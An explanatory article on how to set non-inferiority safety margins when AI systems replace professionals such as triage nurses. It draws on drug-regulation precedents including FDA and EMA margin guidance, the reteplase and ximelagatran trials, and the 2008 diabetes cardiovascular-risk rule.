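# Setting comparative safety margins for AI that replaces human professionals

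## Comparing an AI system with a human professional

When an AI system takes over a decision from a nurse, doctor or driver, someone has to say how much harm it may cause compared with the person it replaces. A comparative safety margin is the largest shortfall against the human, expressed as a number, that a regulator, hospital or other authority will accept. Drug regulators have used such margins for decades, because it is often unethical to leave a control group untreated, and a new drug is then tested against an established one. For AI, such margins are mostly missing. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't specify the level. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) found no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling that does. They ask whether an AI system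 should match an average human or do better, and if better, by how much.

### The decision and the harm

In most American emergency departments, a nurse triages arriving patients, sorting them by urgency on a five-level scale called the Emergency Severity Index. The nurse may undertriage, leaving a gravely ill patient waiting, or overtriage, tying up staff and beds for someone who could have waited. Software already does similar work. NICE, the body that evaluates treatments and technology for the health service in England, has conditionally cleared DERM, an AI system that triages skin lesions in patients with suspected cancer. According to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, clinics may use DERM with or without a professional reviewing the lesions it identifies as non-cancer, and without that review the AI has replaced a professional for those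 patients.

A comparison needs a harm rate and a comparator, and both are easy to get wrong. The harm rate is the share of decisions, cases or miles that end in a defined harm. The comparator is the treatment, person or practice that the new option has to match or beat.

In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) checked triage in 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments against the care that patients turned out to need. Undertriage occurred in 3.3% of visits, but triage identified only 66% of critically ill patients, missing 34%. The two error rates differ mainly because the first is a share of all visits and the second is a share of critically ill patients. An increase of one percentage point would be a large deterioration relative to 3.3% but a small one relative to 34%. Undertriage also varied threefold between departments,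 so the professionals have no single error rate even on one measure.

The choice of comparator can also make a system look safer than it is. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 100 real requests from doctors for a specialist's advice, with variants of each, and had physicians rate thousands of possible actions. Directly following the AI's recommendations risked severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst, compared with 37% for an imaginary doctor who did nothing. Even the worst system did much better than that comparator, but a hospital thinking of replacing physicians needs to know how the system compares with physicians. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a definition of harm that counted only bad advice would have missed most of them.

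### Three claims and a sign convention

A developer who calls an AI system "as safe as a professional" could mean several things. To keep them apart, let the difference D always be the AI's harm rate minus the professionals' harm rate. A positive D means that the AI does more harm. The possible claims are then:

- The AI is better: D is below zero.
- The AI is no worse within a margin: D is below M, where M is the margin, a positive number fixed before the study.
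- The AI is below a fixed limit: its own harm rate is under some ceiling L, whatever the professionals' rate may be.

A study can only estimate D, because chance affects any finite sample. Researchers therefore report a confidence interval, the range of true values compatible with the data at a stated level of confidence. If they repeated the study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain D. They can conclude that the AI is better only if the whole interval lies below zero, and that it is no worse than the margin allows only if the upper end of the interval, called the upper confidence limit, lies below M.

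That second rule comes from drug trials, where the finding is called non-inferiority. An ordinary trial starts from the hypothesis that two treatments do equally well and tries to reject it. A non-inferiority trial starts from the hypothesis that the new treatment is unacceptably worse:

H₀: D ≥ M  
H₁: D < M

The new option passes only if there is enough data to reject H₀. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the FDA, the American drug regulator, uses the same hypotheses. It subtracts the new drug's effect from the control drug's, so a larger number is again worse for the new option. With a 95% interval, an option whose true shortfall is exactly M has about a 2.5% chance of passing. For drugs, the margin also cannot exceed M1, the whole effect that the established drug is assumed to have over no treatment. Regulators usually use a smaller margin,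 M2, which is the largest loss they judge acceptable.

The FDA warns that a successful non-inferiority trial will only rarely support calling two drugs equivalent. Schumi and Wittes (2011) explain in *Through the looking glass* that equivalence requires the confidence interval to stay inside the margin at both ends, a test suited to generic copies of a drug. Non-inferiority sets no limit on how much better the new option may be.

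A safety case can also make a comparative claim and an absolute claim together. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) examines an AI reviewer that evaluates tenders alongside a human reviewer. The pair had an inconsistency rate of 2.8%, which the paper judged to be no worse than that of two human reviewers and, with 95% confidence, below a preset limit of 5%. However, a low inconsistency rate does not show that the evaluations were correct, because two reviewers can agree on the wrong bid.

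### One set of results, two verdicts

Suppose that professionals triage 10,000 urgent cases and miss 200 of them, or 2.0%. An AI system triages another 10,000 and misses 220, or 2.2%. (The figures are invented.) D is 0.2 percentage points. Its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance moves such an estimate, is

√(0.022 × 0.978 / 10,000 + 0.020 × 0.980 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0020,

or 0.20 points. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, which gives about −0.2 to 0.6 points.

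The AI would fail if the hospital had set a margin of 0.5 points, because the interval for the difference in miss rates has an upper limit of 0.6. It would pass on the same data with a margin of 0.75 points. The data do not show that the AI is better than the professionals, since the interval includes zero. The interval for the AI's own miss rate is about 1.9% to 2.5%, so the AI would meet a fixed limit of 3% but not one of 2%.

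Small differences in the margin matter when the caseload is large. NICE's *Committee discussion* of DERM puts dermatology referrals in the UK at 1.2 million a year. About 60% of them are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and 6% of those prove to be cancer, which is roughly 43,000 cancers a year. If an AI system handled all of those urgent referrals, widening the margin from 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points would allow about 110 more missed cancers a year.

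### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The interval in the triage example includes zero, so a conventional test would report no significant difference between the AI and the professionals. This does not show that they perform alike. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, treated that misreading as a far greater problem than making too much of a significant but trivial difference.

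Shrinking the study makes the trouble plain. With 1,000 urgent cases on each side, and 20 misses against 22, the rates are the same as before but the interval runs from about −1.1 to 1.5 points. There is still no significant difference. Yet the data are compatible with an AI that misses nearly three-quarters more urgent patients than the professionals do. A developer who only had to avoid a significant difference would do best to run a tiny study. A margin removes that incentive, because a small study has a wide interval and a wide interval fails. (Size alone does not make a study trustworthy: it also needs assay sensitivity, the ability to have detected a difference of a specified size had there been one.)

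The AI literature sometimes treats the lack of a significant difference as evidence of equal performance. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata et al., 2025) pooled studies of generative AI in diagnosis and reported no significant difference in performance between the models and physicians overall. Physicians were 9.9 points more accurate, with a confidence interval from −2.3 to 22.0. If wrong diagnoses are the harm, D is 9.9 points, and the models would have failed any margin of 22 points or less. The studies date from June 2024 or earlier and mostly tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they don't show what current systems can do, but the same inference would be a mistake with newer systems too.

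### Worse, and still passing

If the triage study instead had 100,000 urgent cases on each side, with the same miss rates, the interval would narrow to roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. The AI would then pass the margin of 0.5 that it failed before. But the whole interval would lie above zero, so the study would also show that the AI is worse than the professionals, though by less than the margin.

Schumi and Wittes set out five ways in which an interval can fall against zero and a margin. With a margin of 0.5 points, they look like this:

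| 95% interval for D, in points | Compared with zero | Compared with the margin |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 to −0.1 | AI better | Passes |
| −0.3 to 0.3 | No difference shown | Passes |
| −0.2 to 0.6 | No difference shown | Fails |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | AI worse | Passes |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | AI worse | Fails |

Researchers can use the same confidence interval to test for non-inferiority and then for superiority. They do not need to correct for multiple testing, provided that they fixed the margin beforehand.

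The "worse but passes" row is uncommon in medicine. Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2017), in *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations*, reviewed 182 non-inferiority comparisons from five leading medical journals and found three such cases. One trial compared radiotherapy aimed at the site of a breast tumour with radiotherapy of the whole breast. Cancer came back locally 0.7 percentage points more often after the targeted treatment, with an interval of 0.04 to 1.4, and the margin was 2.5. Such a result can be acceptable if the new option has another advantage, such as fewer side effects or a lower cost. In 11% of the trials, however, Aberegg and colleagues found no such advantage, stated or implied.

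### When there is more than one harm

The triage example counts only missed urgent cases. A system can reduce those by raising more alarms, so a real comparison has to count false alarms too. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system with emergency physicians at a hospital in Busan. Both read the same heart tracings for signs of a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment, and the physicians could not see the AI's output until they had recorded their own reading. A panel of specialists decided which answer was right. The AI missed 3.3% of these heart attacks, and the physicians missed 31.7%. The AI also raised a false alarm in 24.1% of the patients without such a heart attack, compared with 15.5% for the physicians.

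The study had set a margin of 5 points for each kind of error. The AI was superior on missed heart attacks but failed non-inferiority on false alarms. D for false alarms was 8.6 points, and the upper limit of an interval cannot be lower than its estimate, so the upper limit was above the margin.

Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, expect a similar trade-off in emergency triage generally. In their scenarios, which are projections rather than observed outcomes, AI misses 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits and raises 45 to 120 more false alarms. Most of the evidence they reviewed measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Harm rates can be calculated only once someone chooses the score above which a patient counts as urgent, and they caution that good ranking does not establish superiority at the cut-offs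 clinicians would use. Lowering the cut-off reduces missed patients but increases false alarms. Whoever sets a safety margin therefore needs either a separate margin for each harm or a judgement about how many extra false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed patient.

### Four positions on the standard

People who agree on this arithmetic still disagree about what standard an AI system should have to meet. Some would let it replace professionals once studies show that it is no worse than they are, within a stated margin. Others would require it to be safer than the professionals it replaces. A third group wants a fixed limit on failures, regardless of how well humans do. A fourth would authorise AI in stages, under human supervision, and widen its role as evidence from real use accumulates.

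## How drug regulators choose a non-inferiority margin

Drug companies test a new drug against an established one mainly when a placebo would be unethical, usually because the established treatment prevents death or irreversible injury. Even then, the international guidelines that the FDA cites allow a placebo in a few cases, such as when the standard treatment is so toxic that many patients refuse it. They also allow placebos when going without treatment would cause discomfort but no serious harm, provided that patients know what they are giving up.

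Without a placebo group, a trial shows only how the two drugs compare. If the old drug did nothing for these patients, a new drug that matched it would do nothing either. The FDA therefore reasons indirectly. If the old drug beat placebo by a certain amount in past trials, and the new drug falls short of the old one by less than that amount, the new drug must have some effect.

The argument concerns only a drug's benefits. The FDA states at the start of its 2016 guidance that the document makes no recommendations about using non-inferiority trials to evaluate a drug's safety. Using the method to decide how much harm an AI system may cause therefore goes beyond the guidance's purpose.

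### Choosing the comparator

The comparator must have a well-defined effect, and the FDA considers the obvious choice to be a single drug already tested against placebo. Where several similar drugs exist, a company may pool their trials. If their effects differ considerably, the FDA suggests using the drug with the largest effect as the comparator. Schumi and Wittes add that the comparison must be a "fair fight", so the trial must not give patients too low a dose of the comparator.

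Aspirin, though a familiar treatment, failed this requirement. Between 1974 and 1980, researchers published six large placebo-controlled trials of aspirin for preventing death after a heart attack. Fewer patients died on aspirin in five of them. In the largest, with about 4,500 patients, 10.9% died on aspirin and 9.7% on placebo. The pooled relative risk was 0.86 (14% fewer deaths), but its 95% interval ran from 0.69 to 1.08, which includes 1, meaning no effect. The FDA concluded that aspirin could not serve as the comparator in a trial that measures deaths. Excluding the largest trial would have made the pooled effect look bigger, but the FDA considers that invalid without an adequate clinical or scientific reason.

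Even well-run trials of drugs for depression, anxiety, insomnia and pain often fail to distinguish an effective drug from placebo, so a company can't assume that the comparator worked in any given trial.

### Estimating the whole effect (M1)

To estimate M1, a company collects all the relevant placebo-controlled trials of the comparator, including failed trials and any run after the drug went on sale. It pools their results in a meta-analysis and uses the cautious end of the 95% confidence interval as M1, rather than the best estimate. The FDA wants caution because an M1 larger than the comparator's real effect could lead it to approve a drug that does nothing.

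If there is only one past trial, the company can't tell how much the effect varies between trials, so the FDA suggests a wider confidence interval, such as 99%, which makes M1 smaller. The company also has to compare the patients, doses, accompanying treatments and outcome definitions in the old trials with those in the new one, because M1 is useful only if the comparator still works as well as it did (the constancy assumption). If the company has a specific reason to doubt this, it can reduce M1 further. The FDA calls this discounting and advises against doing it automatically, for example by halving every estimate.

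Some diseases have no placebo-controlled trials. Doctors began treating bacterial pneumonia with antibiotics before such trials were common, and nobody would run one now. The FDA instead used observational studies of patients treated between 1929 and 1962. Death rates among untreated patients in three studies were about 31%, 41% and 82%, though the last figure came from only 17 people. Among treated patients they ranged from 5% to 17%. The studies were too old and too loosely controlled for the usual calculation, but the gap was so wide that the FDA accepted a margin of about 10 percentage points. It would not accept a margin on similar evidence for a disease from which 40% of patients recover untreated and 55% recover with treatment, because a change in how doctors define the disease could easily produce a 15-point difference.

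### Deciding how much may be lost (M2)

If the margin were M1, a company could replace a life-saving drug with one that is barely better than no treatment. The FDA objects to this, as it objects to a placebo, because patients would lose a benefit they could have had. So it normally asks for the smaller margin, M2.

M2 depends on clinical judgement. In trials that measure heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, it is usually half of M1. Antibiotics tend to have much larger effects compared with no treatment, and for them the FDA commonly accepts an M2 of 10 to 15 percentage points. The FDA allows a wider M2 when the main outcome is reversible, or when the new drug has fewer serious side effects, is easier to tolerate or has another advantage that justifies some loss of effect. It may require a narrower M2 when the comparator's effect is so large that a trial of practical size could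 show that the new drug keeps most of it.

The customary margin of one half reflects practical limits on research as well as a judgement about patients. The FDA acknowledges that 50% is typical at least partly because a trial would often have to be impossibly large to show that a drug keeps 60% or more of the comparator's effect.

Missing M1 is more serious than missing M2. If a trial can't rule out a loss of M1, it has not shown that the drug works, and the FDA would rarely accept the drug. The FDA might still accept a drug that narrowly misses M2, for example if it is shown to keep 48% of the comparator's effect instead of 50%. The FDA was more lenient with Xeloda, a pill for advanced bowel cancer that was meant to keep half of the survival benefit of the standard treatment. One trial showed that patients lost at most 39% of that benefit, but the other could rule out only a loss of more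 than 90%. The FDA relaxed its criterion because there were two trials. It also considered the better tumour responses and Xeloda's close chemical similarity to a drug in the standard treatment.

This flexibility has drawn criticism. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, drug companies complained that the 2010 draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", and the FDA finalised the guidance without a new definition. The European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry objected in its *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"* that the draft set different standards of proof for drugs tested against placebo and drugs tested against another treatment. A placebo trial has to show only that the drug has an effect, whereas M2 requires a drug tested against another treatment to keep a share of that treatment's effect.

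The FDA's reply relies on a 1995 Clinton administration policy statement, which required a new therapy to be as effective as approved alternatives when the disease is life-threatening, can cause irreversible harm, or is contagious with serious consequences for others. That supports having an M2, but it is hard to reconcile with the usual M2, which allows a new drug to keep only half of the approved drug's benefit.

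### Reteplase

Reteplase dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks. When its manufacturer wanted to sell it in the 1990s, doctors already had streptokinase, an older clot-dissolving drug that saved lives, and a placebo trial would have been unethical. The FDA pooled the placebo-controlled trials of streptokinase and found that it had reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower 95% bound of 2.1. M1 was therefore 2.1 points. The FDA then decided that a new drug had to rule out losing more than half of that benefit:

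M2 = 2.1 / 2 = 1.05 percentage points.

In the trial, called INJECT, researchers at 208 centres in nine countries randomly assigned 6,010 heart attack patients to reteplase or streptokinase, without patients or doctors knowing which, and counted deaths over 35 days. In the reteplase group, 270 patients (9.02%) died, compared with 285 (9.53%) in the streptokinase group. D, the new drug's death rate minus the old one's, was −0.51 percentage points.

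The FDA's test used a one-sided 95% limit, equivalent to the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval. According to the American College of Cardiology's *International Joint Efficacy Comparison of Thrombolytics* (2010), that interval ran from −1.74 to 0.73 points. Reteplase passed because 0.73 is below the margin of 1.05. It would also have passed with the stricter two-sided 95% interval, which Wilcox (1995), in *Randomised, double-blind comparison of reteplase double-bolus administration with streptokinase*, put at −1.98 to 0.96 points. The upper end of that interval is also below the investigators' own margin of 1 point.

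The FDA approved the drug in 1996, but *Trials demonstrate clot-busting superiority*, a news report on the approval, describes some of the agency's advisers criticising the 50% requirement as too low. One of them, Alastair Wood of Vanderbilt University, argued that such drugs should keep at least 75% of the comparator's benefit. An FDA reviewer estimated that reteplase kept about 65%, which agrees with the trial's figures, because the upper limit of 0.73 points is about 35% of 2.1. Under Wood's rule the margin would have been about 0.53 points, and reteplase would have failed.

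The same report estimated that a stricter rule would have required trials four or five times as large as INJECT. If two drugs are equally good, the number of patients needed is proportional to the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the size of the trial.

The choice of comparator was also open to question. The manufacturer chose streptokinase because European doctors preferred it, but in the United States a third drug, alteplase, had 75% of the market. Two smaller trials compared reteplase with alteplase, but they measured whether blocked arteries had reopened, not whether patients survived. These trials therefore gave American doctors who normally used alteplase no direct evidence of whether more patients would die if they switched to reteplase.

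The margin covered only deaths. Reteplase reduced heart failure compared with streptokinase but caused significantly more strokes from bleeding in the brain, and no margin set a limit on those strokes.

### Combining the old evidence with the new

The conclusion that reteplase works depends on two uncertain estimates: the effect of streptokinase in the old trials and the difference between the two drugs in INJECT. The FDA describes two ways of combining the estimates.

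Let H be the comparator's estimated benefit over placebo in past trials, and let D now be the new drug's estimated shortfall against the comparator in the new trial. The new drug's estimated benefit over placebo is then H − D. The standard errors of H and D are SE_H and SE_N.

The fixed-margin method works in two steps. The company first takes the lower end of the 95% interval for H as M1, then checks that the upper end of the 95% interval for D lies below it. Because it uses two such intervals, the FDA also calls this the 95%-95% method. To show that the new drug has any effect at all, the company needs

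D + 1.96 × SE_N < H − 1.96 × SE_H,

which is the same as

H − D > 1.96 × (SE_H + SE_N).

The synthesis method treats the old and new results as parts of a single comparison between the new drug and placebo. Since the errors in independent studies are unlikely to be at their worst together, the standard error of that comparison is smaller than the sum of the two, and the condition becomes

H − D > 1.96 × √(SE_H² + SE_N²).

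The fixed-margin method is more conservative because it allows for both estimates being unfavourable at the same time. The sum of two positive numbers is larger than the square root of the sum of their squares, so a drug needs stronger evidence to pass.

The reteplase figures show how much the choice of method matters. If the 2.1-point bound is the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval, SE_H is about 0.26 points. SE_N is about 0.75. The fixed-margin method adds the two to get about 1.01, while the synthesis method combines them to get about 0.79. The estimated benefit of reteplase over placebo is 2.6 + 0.51, or 3.11 points. The same data therefore show a benefit of at least 1.1 points on the fixed-margin method and at least 1.6 on the synthesis method.

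The FDA generally wants the fixed-margin method for showing that a drug has any effect, and it accepts the synthesis method for judging whether the drug keeps enough of the comparator's effect. The fixed-margin method sets the margin as a number before the trial begins, so doctors can ask whether a loss of that size would be tolerable. With the synthesis method, they can specify only a share of the comparator's effect to keep, such as half, without knowing how large that effect is, but the trial may need fewer patients. Both methods depend on the comparator working as well as it used to, and the fixed-margin method's extra caution protects only against small changes in how well it works.

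### Percentage points or ratios

Reteplase's margin was set in percentage points. The FDA later stopped using that kind of margin for clot-dissolving drugs because deaths in the placebo groups of the streptokinase trials had been falling as general care improved. A drug that prevents a constant share of deaths prevents fewer deaths when fewer patients are dying.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug always reduces treatment failures by a quarter. If 80% of untreated patients would fail, the drug lowers that to 60%, a benefit of 20 points. If only 20% would fail, it lowers that to 15%, a benefit of 5 points. Suppose a company derives a 20-point margin from the first group of patients and applies it to the second. A new drug with a failure rate of almost 35% could then be within the margin, although patients would do much better untreated.

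For the next such drug, tenecteplase, the FDA therefore used ratios. The comparator was alteplase, which past trials suggested would reduce the risk of death to no more than 0.78 times the risk on placebo, a reduction of at least 22%. Keeping half of that reduction meant a risk of no more than 0.89 times that on placebo. The largest acceptable ratio between the new drug and alteplase was then

0.89 / 0.78 ≈ 1.14.

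The trial's upper limit was 1.104, and the FDA approved tenecteplase.

Ximelagatran, a blood thinner, failed a similar test against warfarin, which prevents strokes in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Six placebo-controlled trials gave warfarin a pooled relative risk of 0.361, with an upper 95% limit of 0.527. M1 was therefore 1 / 0.527, or about 1.9, meaning that patients without warfarin would have at least that many times the risk of patients taking it. The FDA halved the effect on a logarithmic scale, the natural scale for ratios, which gave an M2 of 1.378.

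In the trial, the risk on ximelagatran was 1.39 times the risk on warfarin, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The difference was not significant, but the upper limit exceeded both M2 and M1, so the trial did not even show that ximelagatran worked. The synthesis method also did not show that the drug kept half of warfarin's effect. That required a test statistic below −1.96, and the statistic was −0.79 with the synthesis method and −0.62 with the fixed-margin method.

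The choice between percentage points and ratios depends on which stays more stable from one group of patients to another. In the FDA's experience, ratios have been steadier for cardiovascular outcomes, but it uses percentage points for antibiotics.

### The European draft

The FDA has not changed its guidance since 2016 and still listed that version as final in March 2026. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is a draft that would replace guidelines from 2000 and 2005. The agency took comments until 31 May 2026 and still listed the guideline as a draft in August.

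The draft distinguishes absolute efficacy, meaning that a drug would beat a placebo, from relative efficacy, meaning that it is not unacceptably worse than the comparator. A company may want to show either one, and the two are easy to confuse in a single trial. For absolute efficacy, the European agency accepts a margin calculated as a share of the comparator's past effect. If past trials estimated that effect at 10 to 16 points on some scale, a company that wanted to keep at least 60% of it would set a margin of 4 points, which is 40% of the lower figure.

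For relative efficacy, the agency does not accept such a calculation as sufficient. The company also has to explain what the loss would mean for patients, because a large effect does not make a large loss acceptable. Losing half of streptokinase's benefit, for instance, would mean about ten more deaths per thousand patients, and a company would have to justify that number as well as the fraction. The agency recommends consulting specialists or patient representatives, especially where clinical evidence is sparse.

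The European draft is also stricter than the FDA about a new drug's other advantages. It does not let a company widen the margin at the planning stage because of advantages the company merely assumes. The company should test for them in the trial, and the regulator can then weigh a modest loss of efficacy against any benefit the trial demonstrates. If an adequate margin would require an unfeasibly large trial, the agency wants the company to admit that it cannot meet the standard, rather than widen the margin to make the trial feasible.

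This rule is better for anyone concerned that self-interest will influence the choice of margin, since the party proposing a margin usually gains from a wide one. But under this rule, some useful drugs may never get a conclusive test.

Unlike the FDA's guidance, the European draft also covers safety. A company can use a non-inferiority comparison to show that a drug does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount compared with another drug, a placebo or no treatment. The agency says the margin should reflect a clinical judgement about how much added risk is acceptable, but it does not give a number.

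### A margin for harm: the diabetes rule

The FDA once supplied such numbers. It had long approved drugs for type 2 diabetes because they lowered blood sugar, which reduces damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes. Patients with diabetes also have a high risk of heart attacks and strokes, and evidence emerged that some treatments might increase that risk. A 2007 meta-analysis of 42 trials linked rosiglitazone, a widely used drug, to a 43% increase in heart attacks (FDA, 2018). In earlier trials of another drug, muraglitazar, patients who took it had a heart attack, had a stroke or died at more than twice the rate of the control group.

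The FDA responded with new guidance, *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008). Companies had to compare the rate of serious cardiovascular events in patients taking the new drug with the rate in a control group. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. If it was below 1.3 before approval, a further trial was generally unnecessary. An independent committee would classify the events without knowing which treatment each patient had received.

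An effectiveness margin such as M1 or M2 has a ceiling, because a drug that loses the comparator's whole effect is no better than a placebo. Past trials provide no equivalent ceiling on how many extra heart attacks are acceptable, so regulators have to set these limits by judgement alone.

The 2008 guidance gives no derivation for either number. The lower one has a traceable origin: the FDA's advisory committee met in July 2008, and most members considered an upper limit of 1.2 to 1.4 reasonable. The choice of 1.8 was probably a matter of practicality. For a drug that truly adds no risk, tested in two groups of equal size, the number of events needed for a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio R is roughly

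4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln R)².

That gives about 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and about 610 for a limit of 1.3. A company could collect the smaller number before approval and leave the larger trial until patients were already using the drug. SUSTAIN-6, a trial designed to rule out 1.8 before approval, required at least 122 events.

To meet an upper limit of 1.3, the observed ratio had to be well below 1.3, because the confidence interval around it also had to fit under the limit. With 610 events, the observed ratio could be no higher than about 1.11. With 122 events and a limit of 1.8, it could be as high as about 1.26. A larger study has a narrower interval, so a higher observed ratio could still meet the 1.8 limit. The FDA therefore added that an observed ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the interval was below 1.8.

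The rule changed whom companies studied. In the main trials supporting saxagliptin's approval, only 3% to 13% of patients had a history of coronary artery disease. SAVOR-TIMI, the later cardiovascular trial of the drug, enrolled 16,492 patients, and nearly 80% had established cardiovascular disease. A harmful effect would be easiest to detect in such patients, and many of them would take the drug once it was on sale.

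By October 2018, companies had completed eight trials under the rule. None found an excess cardiovascular risk, and some found a benefit. Among the 3,297 patients in SUSTAIN-6, those taking semaglutide had significantly fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths than those taking placebo. These results don't show whether the rule was necessary. It looked like an expensive way to confirm that drugs were safe, but companies may have abandoned riskier drugs because they expected them to fail, and without the trials nobody would have known about the benefits.

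The FDA asked its advisers that month whether every new diabetes drug should have to rule out cardiovascular harm, even when nothing in its development had raised concern. In March 2020, the agency proposed a broader approach to safety (Mezher, 2020, *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*). According to Pink Sheet's *Type 2 Diabetes Drugs Can Skip Cardiovascular Outcome Trials*, it withdrew the 2008 guidance, and the new draft emphasised how long patients had taken a drug and how wide a range of patients and harms the trials covered.

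## What goes wrong in non-inferiority trials

In an ordinary drug trial, sloppy work usually hurts the company running it, because blurring the difference between two treatments makes it harder to show that the new one is better. In a non-inferiority trial, the same blurring makes the two groups look alike, which is what the company hopes to show. Schumi and Wittes conclude that such trials "tend to reward the careless". Even in a careful trial, the result depends on how well the comparator worked, and a trial without a placebo group can't measure that.

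### Two drugs that work, or two that don't

Suppose a company compares a new antidepressant with an established one, and half of the patients in each group recover. The confidence interval for the difference is narrow and lies well inside the margin. The trial could give this result if both drugs worked, but also if neither did and half of the patients would have recovered on a placebo.

In a drug trial without a placebo group, assay sensitivity means that the comparator would have beaten a placebo by at least M1 if the trial had included one. Since 1985, American regulations have told companies that claim similarity to explain why both drugs should count as effective, given that similar results can also mean that neither was. (A study comparing an AI system with nurses on cases that anyone would get right has the same flaw.)

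If a new drug beats the control in an ordinary trial, the trial was evidently able to detect a difference, an ability called assay sensitivity. Schumi and Wittes point out that a non-inferiority trial lacks this built-in check, and the FDA accepts that nobody can prove assay sensitivity without a placebo group. The FDA looks instead for indirect support: past trials in which the comparator regularly beat placebo, a close resemblance between those trials and the new one, and evidence that the new trial was run well enough not to hide a difference.

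For many common conditions, the past trials don't provide that support. This is true of depression and pain, and the FDA also lists angina, irritable bowel syndrome and the symptoms of heart failure. Trials that count deaths can have the same problem. Of more than 30 trials of beta blockers after heart attacks, only a small number showed significantly better survival or another cardiovascular benefit. A company that used a beta blocker as its comparator would not know whether its own trial was like the few that detected a benefit.

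The most direct remedy is a third group of patients who take a placebo. If the comparator beats the placebo by about as much as it used to, the trial has assay sensitivity, meaning it could detect a difference between treatments. The European Medicines Agency says a placebo group may be justifiable when a disease is short-lived or slow to progress and a limited time on placebo does no lasting harm. In a trial with only two groups, it expects the company to decide in advance how to assess assay sensitivity. The company should compare the comparator group's results with those from earlier trials, along with the patients, the departures from the protocol and the amount of missing data. If assay sensitivity is doubtful from the start, the agency advises against a two-group non-inferiority trial, and the company may have to show that its drug is better than the comparator.

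### When medical care changes

In placebo-controlled trials, drugs called ACE inhibitors repeatedly reduced deaths from heart failure in patients who were also taking diuretics and often digoxin. Doctors have since added beta blockers and spironolactone to standard treatment, and the FDA says it does not know whether ACE inhibitors still have the same effect in patients who also take those drugs. A margin based on the old trials might therefore be larger than the benefit ACE inhibitors now provide.

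One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows what happens when the constancy assumption fails. An established drug cures 40% of patients and a placebo cures 30%, so M1 is 10 percentage points, and a company that wants to keep half the benefit sets a margin of 5 points. If the established drug's benefit in the new trial is only 8 points, a new drug that passes still has some effect, though possibly less than half of the old drug's. If the benefit has fallen to 4 points, a new drug could pass and be worse than a placebo.

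The confidence interval from the old trials does not capture such changes, and the FDA describes the uncertainty about them as largely unquantifiable.

A company can still look for warning signs. When the FDA reviewed ximelagatran, the blood thinner that failed its comparison with warfarin, it compared the patients in one trial, SPORTIF V, with those in the six older placebo-controlled trials of warfarin. They differed considerably. In SPORTIF V, 81% had a history of high blood pressure, compared with 32% to 55% in the older trials. But warfarin's relative effect had been fairly stable across different kinds of patients, which the FDA found relatively reassuring. In one of the older trials, every patient had already had a stroke or mini-stroke, and the placebo group had 13.3 strokes or similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 3 to 8 in the other five. Warfarin reduced the risk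 by 69% in that trial and by 59% to 79% in four of the others.

The evidence on aspirin was less reassuring, because its apparent effect on deaths after heart attacks shrank from the earlier trials to the later ones. Even if the pooled result had been significant, researchers would have had little reason to expect the average effect in the next trial.

When a company knows its patients will differ from those in the older trials, the European Medicines Agency wants a stricter margin to compensate. If care has changed substantially since those trials, the FDA says a non-inferiority trial may not be justified.

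### How careless conduct helps a drug pass

Schumi and Wittes imagine a trial in which the randomisation fails so badly that half the patients in each group take the new drug and half take the old one. The two groups will have similar results however bad the new drug is. The drug would probably fail an ordinary trial with this fault, because the trial would find no difference between the groups, but it would probably pass a non-inferiority trial.

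Real trials have milder versions of the same fault. Patients stop taking their tablets, or take other medicines that have the same effect. Doctors enrol people who don't have the disease, whom neither drug can help. Staff measure outcomes badly or lose track of patients. The FDA warns that all of these can shrink the observed difference, and that a company usually can't correct for them afterwards.

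The size of the effect is easy to work out for patients who switch drugs. Let D be the new drug's true shortfall, M the margin and SE the standard error of the estimated difference. The chance that the new drug passes is roughly

Φ((M − D) / SE − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If D equals M, the chance is the intended 2.5%. Now suppose that 10% of the patients in each group end up taking the other group's drug. The expected difference between the groups falls to 0.9M − 0.1M, or 0.8M.

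Companies commonly make a trial large enough to give an equally good drug an 80% or 90% chance of passing, which makes M about 2.8 or 3.2 standard errors. Replacing D with 0.8M then gives the unacceptable drug about an 8% or 9% chance of passing. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that the risk of a false pass can rise similarly, from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, when 10% of patients cross over.

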